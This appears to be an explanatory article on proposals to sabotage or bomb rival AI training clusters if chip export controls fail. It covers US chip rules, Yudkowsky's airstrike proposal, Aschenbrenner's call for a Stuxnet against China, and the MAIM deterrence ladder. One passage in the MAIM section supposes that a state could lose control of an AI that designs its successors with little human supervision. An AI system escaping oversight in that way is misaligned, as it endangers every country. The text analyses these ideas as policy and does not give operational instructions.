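# Proposals to sabotage or strike rival AI data centres if chip export controls fail

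## Chip controls, training clusters and the step from denial to attack

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Strategy writers have since asked what a government should do if the restrictions stop working, and some have suggested that it could sabotage the rival's AI data centres or launch military strikes on them. Most of this writing is about the United States and China, though the reasoning would apply to any two powers that compete over AI.

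Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A training cluster is a data centre, or a linked group of them, whose chips work together to train one model. Chip controls are export rules that restrict a rival's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. They are the main tool of compute denial, the policy of keeping compute from a rival to slow its AI development.

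### Why the chips sit together

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on data and adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs, and note that general-purpose models have improved predictably with more compute. A single chip would need centuries to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, so developers divide the work among many thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging partial results. Distance makes that exchange slower and more expensive, so the chips are typically housed together in large data centres.

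Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled a dataset of 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, which together gives roughly 2.5-fold annual growth. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019. The leading system in March 2025 had 200,000, with hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of about 300 megawatts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By late May 2026 it was equivalent to about 760,000 units of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computing equipment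 at the biggest site it tracks can now draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego.

Compute is unusually easy to govern. Sastry and colleagues call it detectable, excludable and quantifiable, because large clusters are conspicuous, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and officials can count chips and measure their speed. Anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public, but chips come from only a few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data centre AI processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A government with influence over these firms can stop chips before they reach a rival.

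Once the chips have arrived, the same physical facts expose a cluster to attack: it occupies a fixed site, needs as much electricity as a city and is visible from above. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permit records to cover 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one way to verify future AI agreements, but an attacker could use them as easily as an inspector could.

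Still, the clusters may be hard to find and attack. More than half of global AI compute lies outside Epoch AI's database. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS on the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks), predicts that China will conceal large clusters and suggests that Washington might learn of major Chinese advances only one or two years late. Pilz and colleagues think power shortages could push companies to divide a training run among several locations, and the CSIS paper cites reports that Chinese developers already do this. An attack on a cluster would also hit only compute, one of the three inputs. The algorithms, the data and any copy of the model kept elsewhere would survive, as would engineers who were not on site.

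CSIS argued that China needs only enough AI chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up, so comparing national totals misses the point. It projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a gap of about three to one before allowing for the better quality of the American chips. On its view, China could still have a competitive cluster despite that gap. This explains why writers who worry about Chinese AI move so quickly from the chip trade to individual sites.

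### How a chip licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and administers the rules. An exporter first checks whether the chip is on the control list, which sorts chips largely by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

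The exporter then checks where the chip is going and who will own it. China belongs to a group of countries under US arms embargoes, and a company with a Chinese parent is restricted even if it takes delivery elsewhere. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with US technology, so the US can restrict chips made in Taiwan.

If the chip, destination and owner bring a sale within the rules, the exporter must apply for a licence, and officials judge the application by a published standard. An application under a "presumption of denial" is almost certain to be refused, according to the law firm Fenwick, while one under "case-by-case review" has a real chance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip bound for China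 must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Without the certification, the presumption of denial still applies.

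Every step in this procedure binds a seller, shipper or operator whom the US government can fine, prosecute or cut off from further supply, but none affects chips already running in Chinese data centres.

### Four ways for controls to fail

Whether controls have failed depends on what they were for. A December 2024 Carnegie Endowment article described a "strategy of control" whose advocates want to preserve a lead but accept that it will not last forever. CSIS likewise says the controls should raise the cost of competing until improvised supplies no longer suffice, rather than impose a perfect embargo. By that standard, a smuggled shipment is only a leak, and the controls fail when the rival can train frontier models nearly as soon as it could have without them. This can happen in four ways that call for different responses.

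Buyers can get around chip export controls by smuggling chips or by renting the use of them. The quantities smuggled are so uncertain that CSIS left them out of its count. Renting is simpler, and for years it was legal. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, and kept that position in 2014. Chinese companies could therefore use chips abroad that they could not buy, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that gap in November 2026. A government can respond to smuggling and renting with better rules and more inspectors. Force would be a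 poor response to renting, because the chips are in a third country and often belong to someone other than the rival.

The rival can also learn to make its own chips. CSIS attributed about 1.9 million of China's projected 4.6 million chips to domestic production. In July 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James 2026) relayed a report that a Chinese developer had finished a 1-gigawatt site using only domestic chips and had switched on part of it. But power is a poor measure of computing capacity when chips differ in quality. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one large Huawei site had just 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, opponents of controls add that denial speeds up the switch to domestic chips, and they point to US restrictions on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign space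 industries to grow. Washington can slow a rival's chip production by withholding chipmaking machines, but no export rule can reach a rival that has the whole supply chain at home. The argument that attack is the only remaining means of denial is strongest in that case.

Better algorithms are another way round chip controls, because they produce the same capability from less compute. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the limits of governing AI through chips, along with specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. CSIS expects China to look for algorithmic breakthroughs, as they would make American controls less relevant. They would also make attacks on clusters less relevant, because if a frontier model needs a tenth of the chips, the rival can train it in a smaller, less visible place and replace what it loses sooner.

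Finally, a government can relax its own rules, as Washington did with the licensing change of January 2026. The controls may have been working until then. A government that has chosen to sell can still stop selling, so it has not run out of peaceful means, and it would have trouble explaining why it needed to destroy chips it had licensed.

### Sabotage, strikes and their timing

Sabotage here means deliberate damage or disruption short of open military attack, carried out by cyber means or by insiders. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and which researchers discovered in 2010. The United States and Israel are usually held responsible, but neither has formally admitted to it. A kinetic attack is physical destruction by military means such as missiles, drones or bombs. In November 1943, for example, American bombers raided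 a plant in occupied Norway that produced heavy water for German nuclear research.

Those two words describe the means of an attack, while "preventive" and "pre-emptive" describe why the attacker acts when it does. A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. The standard example is Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor, when Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was years away from one. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to attack. Israel gave that reason for destroying much of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, as Egyptian troops massed in Sinai, although historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. Either kind of attack can use either means. Stuxnet was preventive sabotage, and the 1981 raid was a preventive kinetic attack.

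An attack on a training cluster would nearly always be preventive, because a half-trained model poses no immediate threat. The attacker would fear what the model's owner could do with it, or what the model itself might do, months or years later. A writer who calls such an attack pre-emptive is also claiming that the danger is already close, and has to defend that claim.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

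Two claims about chip controls and attacks on data centres are often made together. The fallback claim is that attack is a government's next option once chip controls fail. The expectation claim is that having chip controls makes people more likely to consider later attacks legitimate.

The fallback claim and the expectation claim can each be true without the other. If controls collapsed and a government prepared to sabotage its rival's clusters because it saw nothing else that would work in time, the fallback claim would be true. The expectation claim would still be false if the government's allies condemned the plan as strongly as they would have had chips never been restricted, or more strongly because they now saw the controls as the first step in a hostile campaign. Alternatively, years of controls might accustom officials and voters to think of Chinese compute as a threat, so that they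 would tolerate an attack that once seemed outlandish. The expectation claim would then be true, but the fallback claim would be false if the government responded to failed controls by tightening them, negotiating a treaty or building faster at home.

"Next option" could mean that attack comes next on a planner's list, that a government would in fact turn to it, or that it ought to. The first is easy to show, since planners list many things that nobody does. One argument for moving from denial to attack doesn't depend on this ambiguity. Advocates of control, in the Carnegie Endowment's account, often expect sudden breakthroughs, and if they are right, holding a rival back even briefly may be worth a great deal. Anyone who values a few months that highly has a reason to seek them by other means when export rules no longer provide them. This argument leaves out the harm and risk of an attack,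 which are far greater than those of export controls. Wrecking a data centre destroys someone else's property, may kill the people who work there, and invites retaliation, whereas a state that refuses to sell a chip is withholding its own side's goods.

### What "legitimate" can mean

The expectation claim also depends on the meaning of "legitimate", which has at least three senses. One is "lawful". The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. Many lawyers would extend self-defence to an imminent attack, but far fewer would extend it to a danger that may arise years later. Cyber sabotage is harder to classify because lawyers disagree about how much damage software must do before its use counts as force.

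People also call an attack legitimate when they think it morally justified, which usually depends on the gravity of the threat, the harm to bystanders and whether milder options remained. The third sense is political, and means that officials, allies and the public will accept the attack. In practice, an attack can be legitimate in one sense but not in another. The United States joined the unanimous Security Council vote condemning the 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor, but a decade later, after the Gulf War, some American officials praised the raid.

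US chip export controls can do little to make a preventive strike lawful, because they don't change the UN Charter. They could matter morally, as evidence that the government tried something milder first, though that defence weakens if the government loosened the controls itself. They could have the most effect on whether a strike is politically acceptable, because officials who defend the controls have to keep telling allies and voters that a rival's compute is a danger.

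## 2022 to 2024: the aims of chip controls and the first proposals to destroy compute

Three weeks before the first chip controls appeared, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind them at a technology summit. His speech replaced the goal that had guided American policy for years. Sullivan said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the government had followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

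The change affects how officials judge a rival's progress. The aim of staying two generations ahead can still be met when China moves to better chips, provided American firms have advanced as well. If the aim is the largest possible lead, every Chinese advance counts as a loss, and no level of Chinese capability is acceptable.

Sullivan also wanted export controls to do more than keep technology from adversaries. He said the restrictions that the United States and its allies had placed on Russia that year had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that controls could be a "new strategic asset" to harm adversaries and, over time, weaken their forces on the battlefield. Russia was at war, and Sullivan did not propose treating China the same way, but he also spoke of a competitor, evidently China, that was determined to overtake the United States in technology.

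### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department announced two rules that would restrict China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips with military applications, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* outlines the four parts of the main rule. The Bureau added advanced chips to the control list, extended its reach over goods that foreign factories make with American technology, required licences for certain users and uses (including supercomputers), and restricted the help that Americans could give to advanced chipmaking in China. Under the last part, an American engineer might need a licence to keep servicing a machine that a Chinese plant already owned.

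The Bureau of Industry and Security's main rule was meant both to deny China the chips and to inhibit their manufacture there, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' note *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022).

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips and was soon selling them in China as the A800 and H800. CSIS counts about 790,000 of these chips in China's stock and names Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance as confirmed buyers. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the test of connection speed and judged chips by their total processing performance. It also limited performance per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from getting the same result by combining many smaller chips. The new rule ended legal sales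 of both models to China. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Biden administration also extended its restrictions on the best AI chips to other countries, including some in the Middle East.

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, described the purpose more bluntly than the rules did. She warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to stay under the limit and it still enabled China to do AI, she would control it the next day.

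### How lawyers and Chinese officials read the aim

American lawyers treated the 2022 rules as unusual. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) described a new approach to "technology containment" and traced it to Sullivan's speech. According to Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, senior officials hailed the change as a paradigm shift.

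China went further. The day after the announcement, a foreign ministry spokeswoman accused the United States of abusing export controls to hobble Chinese companies and preserve American technological hegemony. China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the following March Xi Jinping said that Western countries, led by the United States, were containing, encircling and suppressing China. In an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Lamb (2022) discussed Sullivan's remarks alongside the new US National Security Strategy, which he said reflected a Cold War mentality.

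Sullivan rejected that reading. In a speech in April 2023 he denied that the measures were a technology blockade and said they were tailored to military concerns. He later told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the policy in the Biden years was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely so that it did not lead to conflict. On that account, chip controls were part of an effort to avoid a clash, and nothing in his 2022 speech suggests that he saw force as the next step.

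Officials therefore declared two outcomes unacceptable. The Commerce Department said it was concerned that advanced chips would strengthen China's military. Sullivan had the much broader concern that China might close the gap in advanced computing at all, and Raimondo warned about Chinese AI in general. CSIS later took the broader view, arguing that the controls had always been about AI, with chips only the means, and that they aimed to push China back as far as possible.

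The expectation claim depends on the broad version, since only that version makes a large Chinese training cluster a threat regardless of its use. But none of these officials said what the United States would do if China caught up anyway. On Iran, by contrast, presidents of both parties named a line and a possible response: they said that they would not let the country obtain a nuclear weapon and that they kept military options open. "As large of a lead as possible" includes neither. A later government that wanted to attack a Chinese cluster could therefore cite the controls as evidence of long-standing concern, but it could not say that the United States had warned China.

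### Destroying Taiwan's chip plants

Strategists had begun to discuss destroying chip supplies before the controls existed. In November 2021, *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), published in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip plants, above all those of TSMC, if China invaded.

McKinney and Harris thought China could probably take Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst had told them that China's forces aimed to do so within 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. A threat to defeat the invasion was therefore losing credibility, and a threat of general war with China was too dangerous. They turned instead to deterrence by punishment, convincing an attacker that it would lose more than it gained even if the attack succeeded.

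Chip plants suited this purpose because China depended on them. Only 6 per cent of the chips used in China in 2020 came from domestic factories. Without TSMC, Chinese high-tech industry would stall in the middle of a war, and the economic damage would last for years and threaten the growth on which the Communist Party's standing rests. To make the threat credible, McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that a confirmed invasion would trigger, along with plans to evacuate the engineers. In the Second World War, Sweden had similarly threatened to wreck the iron ore mines that Germany wanted. McKinney and Harris also argued that Washington should reassure China by restating that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that China would find it easier to leave things as they were.

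The plan also suggested that Taiwan could publicise plans to fire missiles at chip factories on the mainland, and that the United States could prepare an embargo on chip exports to China. It therefore combined denying China chips with destroying its chip factories, eleven months before the October rules. But both measures depended on an invasion, so the missile strikes would be a response to a war that China had started, unlike a peacetime attack on a training cluster.

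American politicians took up the idea in 2023. Robert O'Brien, who had been Donald Trump's national security adviser, said in March that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. In May Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, mentioned threatening to blow up TSMC as one of the ideas in circulation, though he did not endorse it. Elbridge Colby, whom Trump later nominated to run policy at the Pentagon, went further. *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan* reports that he considered it imperative to destroy the plants if China was about to capture them, and did not want to leave the job to Taiwan. This was a large change from the proposal by McKinney and Harris, who had wanted Taiwan's own leaders to make the threat.

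Taiwan's defence minister said that his country would not let the United States blow up TSMC. China's Taiwan Affairs Office had already published a full-page rebuttal of the original article. According to McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, sources linked to China then spread the claim that Washington meant to destroy the company, almost always without mentioning that an invasion would have to come first. McKinney was defending his own proposal, but the omission is important because it makes a wartime plan to keep factories from an invader look like an American plot against a friendly country's industry.

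Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected that losing TSMC would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year. McKinney replied that an invasion would do enormous economic damage anyway, and that she was assuming Washington would go on buying advanced chips from an occupied Taiwan. Others thought destroying the plants was unnecessary because China could not run them without parts from ASML, the Dutch supplier. McKinney answered that relying on this was almost an invitation to seize the plants, since Chinese engineers had already got surprisingly far with older machines and would probably find a workable solution eventually.

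A third reply, *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* in The National Interest, recommended denying China chips instead of destroying the factories. It argued that Taiwan's forces would need chips for their own missiles, and that a simple embargo on chips for China would have the desired effect. At least some people in this debate therefore saw chip controls as a reason to leave the factories standing.

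McKinney also described an alternative to explosives, citing a May 2024 Bloomberg report that ASML could remotely shut down its most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan. He thought this was a cleaner way to make the same threat, and that outsiders would find it more credible because a Dutch company and the Dutch government would be involved.

McKinney also argues that export controls undermine this kind of deterrence, because China cannot lose chips by going to war if it already cannot buy them in peacetime. If Chinese companies learn to do without Taiwan, the threat will no longer deter China. If they fail to, Chinese leaders may conclude that seizing the island is the only way to catch up. The evidence that they think this way is thin. McKinney mentions a prominent Chinese economist who called in 2022 for the seizure of TSMC and a columnist who saw Taiwan's chip industry as a springboard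 for China's economy, but he concedes that such examples may not settle the matter.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, add another motive: China might want to cut the United States off from Taiwan's chips. They thought the United States was unlikely to become much less dependent on the island's chip industry before 2030. If Chinese leaders feared that an American breakthrough was near, they could slow it by taking Taiwan, and waiting would make this less effective as TSMC expanded in Arizona. They still expect politics to matter most in any decision about Taiwan, and they doubt that Xi believes AGI is imminent. Their argument nevertheless shows that either side could try to deny the other compute, and that the side less able to do so through export controls may have more reason to use force.

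### Yudkowsky's halt and the air strike

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, feared that advanced AI would kill everyone, whoever built it. In March 2023 an open letter called on AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. A week later TIME published his response, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), which argued that the letter asked for far too little.

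Yudkowsky wrote that six months would not help much. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to get from the idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it did not kill literally everyone, could well take at least half as long. He also argued that researchers could not learn from their mistakes, as engineers usually do, because the first serious mistake with a system much smarter than its makers would kill everyone. He thought everyone would most likely die if such a system were built under anything like the conditions of the time.

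If Yudkowsky was right about that, a halt with exceptions would be nearly useless, because a single developer who carried on could kill everyone. The halt would have to be worldwide and indefinite, and bind governments and armies as well as companies. He proposed to enforce it by controlling compute. States would shut down all large clusters, cap the computing power that anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. They would also sign agreements to stop the work from moving abroad and track every GPU sold (GPUs are the chips that most AI developers use).

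In the passage that made the article famous, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

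Yudkowsky's proposal resembles the fallback claim in that states would track chips and negotiate first, and would bomb a cluster only if it was built anyway. But its aim is incompatible with Sullivan's. Sullivan wanted the United States to lead by as much as possible, while Yudkowsky wanted everyone to stop and called anyone who talked of arms races a fool. An American cluster would break his moratorium just as a Chinese one would, so a government that cited him to justify bombing a rival's data centre while it kept training its own models would have misread him.

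Reaction focused on Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb data centres. Vice ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, although its text more carefully described him as demanding that readers fear AI more than the chance that his policy would cause a nuclear war. Readers who shared some of his worries argued about which countries he wanted to bomb. In a discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter took him to mean that international treaties need to be enforced. Another pointed out that he had proposed attacks on any country that built AI above a certain level, whether or not it had signed a treaty.

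Yudkowsky clarified that he meant force used by states to uphold an international agreement, not violence by individuals. This answered people who thought he was encouraging vigilantes, but not the commenter. The article explicitly covers a country outside the agreement, and a treaty does not normally bind states that have refused to join it. To those states, the strike would be an attack by a group of powerful countries enforcing their own rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute returned to the problem in 2025 with a draft treaty.

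How reasonable the policy seems depends first on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on LessWrong wrote that most people would find the proposals deranged if the risk were about 1 per cent and would agree with them if it were 50 per cent or more. Even if the risk is high, a strike would have to prevent the dangerous system and not just delay it, which is doubtful if the engineers and algorithms survive. The attacked country would also have to refrain from retaliation that killed more people than the strike could be expected to save. Yudkowsky makes his strongest case about the size of the danger and says much less about whether bombing would remove it.

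### What Aschenbrenner wrote about chips and attacks

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024. The Carnegie Endowment credits it with the clearest statement of the case for keeping AI technology within a small club of US allies. Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by about 2027 and, soon afterwards, superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He discussed both chip controls and attacks on training clusters but never proposed the attacks as a remedy for failed controls.

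In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner called the export controls "an incredibly prescient move" but argued that they would not be enough. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's equivalent delivered only two to three times less performance for the money. Making the chips is a small part of a data centre's cost, so China could afford to pay more for them. He expected electricity to limit the largest clusters before chips did, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. The American advantage in algorithms might be worth a cluster ten times larger, but security at American laboratories was so weak that he expected China to steal the algorithms.

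His remedies were defensive. He wanted the United States to secure its laboratories, build its clusters at home rather than in friendly dictatorships, and bring AI development into a government project. He had little faith in a treaty between equals. He argued that the Cold War powers each kept thousands of warheads when they cut their arsenals, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, cheating would bring an enormous advantage, and neither side could trust the other to wait. He therefore wanted the United States to get clearly ahead and then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

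Aschenbrenner mainly discussed attacks on data centres as something to expect. He wrote that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", at least initially, and explained in a footnote that everyone would have a big incentive to disable enemy superintelligence clusters before their owners pulled away for good. He did not recommend such strikes there. In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, he wrote that the United States would have to protect its own data centres against sabotage or outright attack. He also wanted it to establish a non-proliferation regime for superintelligence and enforce it if necessary. "Enforce" could cover an air strike, and he noted elsewhere that American military power ultimately stood behind the nuclear non-proliferation regime. But the passage on enforcement named Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups, and he did not say that the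 United States should strike Chinese clusters.

The footnote also fits badly with the fallback claim. On Aschenbrenner's reasoning, the state that fears being left behind has the strongest reason to disable its rival's cluster. That state would be China if chip controls worked and the United States pulled far ahead, or the United States if the controls failed and China took the lead. Aschenbrenner hoped that a large and obvious American lead would persuade China to negotiate, but he does not show why a desperate government would choose negotiation over sabotage.

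Reviewers have questioned Aschenbrenner's claims about politics more than his claims about technology. Lawfare pointed out in August 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his own thesis. Two years after publication, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found his forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. It also noted that Washington had loosened its export controls when Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten security.

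Aschenbrenner went further in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview released in June 2024. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that a missile could destroy a data centre, and Aschenbrenner agreed that China would have an enormous incentive to strike if it saw the United States about to take a decisive lead. He said Washington would probably have to protect its data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, as it had protected West Berlin, and called this "a terrible option".

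A few minutes later, Patel asked whether China might blow up an American data centre. Aschenbrenner replied that China could also act without revealing that it was responsible. When Patel brought up Stuxnet, Aschenbrenner said that "we need to be working on a Stuxnet for the Chinese project". This was the closest he came to recommending an attack on Chinese compute. He did not make it conditional on chip controls failing, and he moved on to Taiwan without explaining what the sabotage would achieve.

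## March and April 2025: sabotage proposed as a deterrent between great powers

In March 2025, nine months after Aschenbrenner called for a Stuxnet against the Chinese project, three Americans argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that sabotage would be most useful as a threat (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They proposed that great powers could keep one another from racing to superintelligence if each expected its rivals to disable the attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

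They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

### Why a rival's lead would threaten survival

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the claim that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so a country that had it alone could acquire new weapons faster than others could respond. They distinguish two degrees of advantage. Under "subnuclear dominance", nuclear weapons would still deter an all-out attack, but the leading state could overpower its rivals by other means, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. Under a "strategic monopoly", rivals' nuclear weapons would no longer protect them, and they would be at the leading state's mercy. AI might bring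 this about by finding their hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or by making possible a missile defence that stopped any retaliation.

The leading state might instead lose control of its AI, especially if its developers let AI systems design their own successors with little human supervision. An AI that nobody controlled would endanger every country. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether or not the leading state keeps control, so spies' reports that the engineers are careful and competent would not reassure it.

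Hendrycks and colleagues then argue that a state in this position would act. They point out that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that fear of a rising rival can lead people to consider a preventive attack, but they are poor evidence that governments carry one out, since the Soviet Union and China both built their arsenals and nobody bombed them. If AI is different, it is probably because of the means of attack. Attacking Soviet or Chinese nuclear plants risked a major war, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could sabotage an AI project with relative ease.

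A government that expects rivals to disable its project before it is finished has little reason to spend enormous sums starting it. McKinney and Harris had wanted China to expect that invading Taiwan would leave it worse off even if the invasion succeeded. Under MAIM, a state should instead expect its attempt to fail.

MAIM depends on a state's willingness to act first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly call the sabotage "preventive". The air strike Yudkowsky proposed was supposed to enforce a worldwide halt, but MAIM requires no agreement between states. Each state decides for itself which foreign projects are intolerable, and it can keep training its own models as long as its rivals tolerate them.

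*Superintelligence Strategy* is inconsistent about whether this standoff already exists. In the abstract, MAIM "already describes the strategic picture". In the executive summary the world is "already approaching" it, and in the introduction it "could emerge". If the standoff exists, governments only have to recognise it. Otherwise, some government would first have to develop the means of sabotage and convince its rivals that it would use them.

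### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of hostile steps, from the mildest to the most severe. Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist whose willingness to think about the unthinkable the authors want to revive, once drew up a ladder with 44 rungs. The one in *Superintelligence Strategy* has five:

1. Espionage: intelligence agencies find out what a rival's project is doing and how far it has got.
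2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers damage the project and conceal what they have done.
3. Overt cyberattack: hackers disrupt the project in a way that its owners cannot miss.
4. Kinetic attack: armed forces destroy data centres.
5. Wider hostilities: the state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI, and the dispute becomes a general military confrontation.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that "kinetic attacks are likely unnecessary". They want states to improve their ability to disable AI projects with cyberattacks so that they don't have to resort to missiles. In a table of the problems their strategy raises, they class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" technical task, one with clear boundaries and a clear test of success.

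The argument still depends partly on the threat of physical attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls sabotage relatively easy, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to "potential kinetic strikes on datacenters". It also questions whether a state could protect its project by building underground, because construction would take years longer, cost far more and still not keep out a disloyal employee. Without the possibility of a kinetic attack, a state that defended its networks well and vetted its staff might expect its project to survive, and the threat would no longer be "assured".

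Secrecy lowers the risk of retaliation for sabotage but also weakens its deterrent effect, because a government that blames a failed training run on a software fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve. The paper proposes that each side's readiness to sabotage should be common knowledge even if particular operations stay secret. That would work best if rivals had already seen some sabotage succeed, but no government has publicly admitted to disabling a foreign training run.

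Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. This is consistent with their theory, since a deterrent that works never has to be used. But the threat is credible only if somebody has prepared to carry it out, so a government that followed their advice would spend years of peacetime preparing to attack foreign data centres.

### Keeping the standoff stable

A threat deters only if the rival believes that holding back will keep it safe. A government that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Most of the measures Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for maintaining MAIM either provide this reassurance or limit the damage if deterrence fails.

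They want each power to tell the others what it would regard as intolerable and how it would respond, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They do not say exactly where the line should be. Their table lists defining the thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and have no purely technical solution. They describe the trigger as a destabilising bid for dominance, which does not make the line much clearer. By their own account, several projects that aim eventually to build superintelligence are already under way, funded by some of the world's most powerful companies. If that aim alone justified sabotage, the sabotage should already have begun. The line must therefore come later in a project's development, when outsiders will find it harder to see what is happening.

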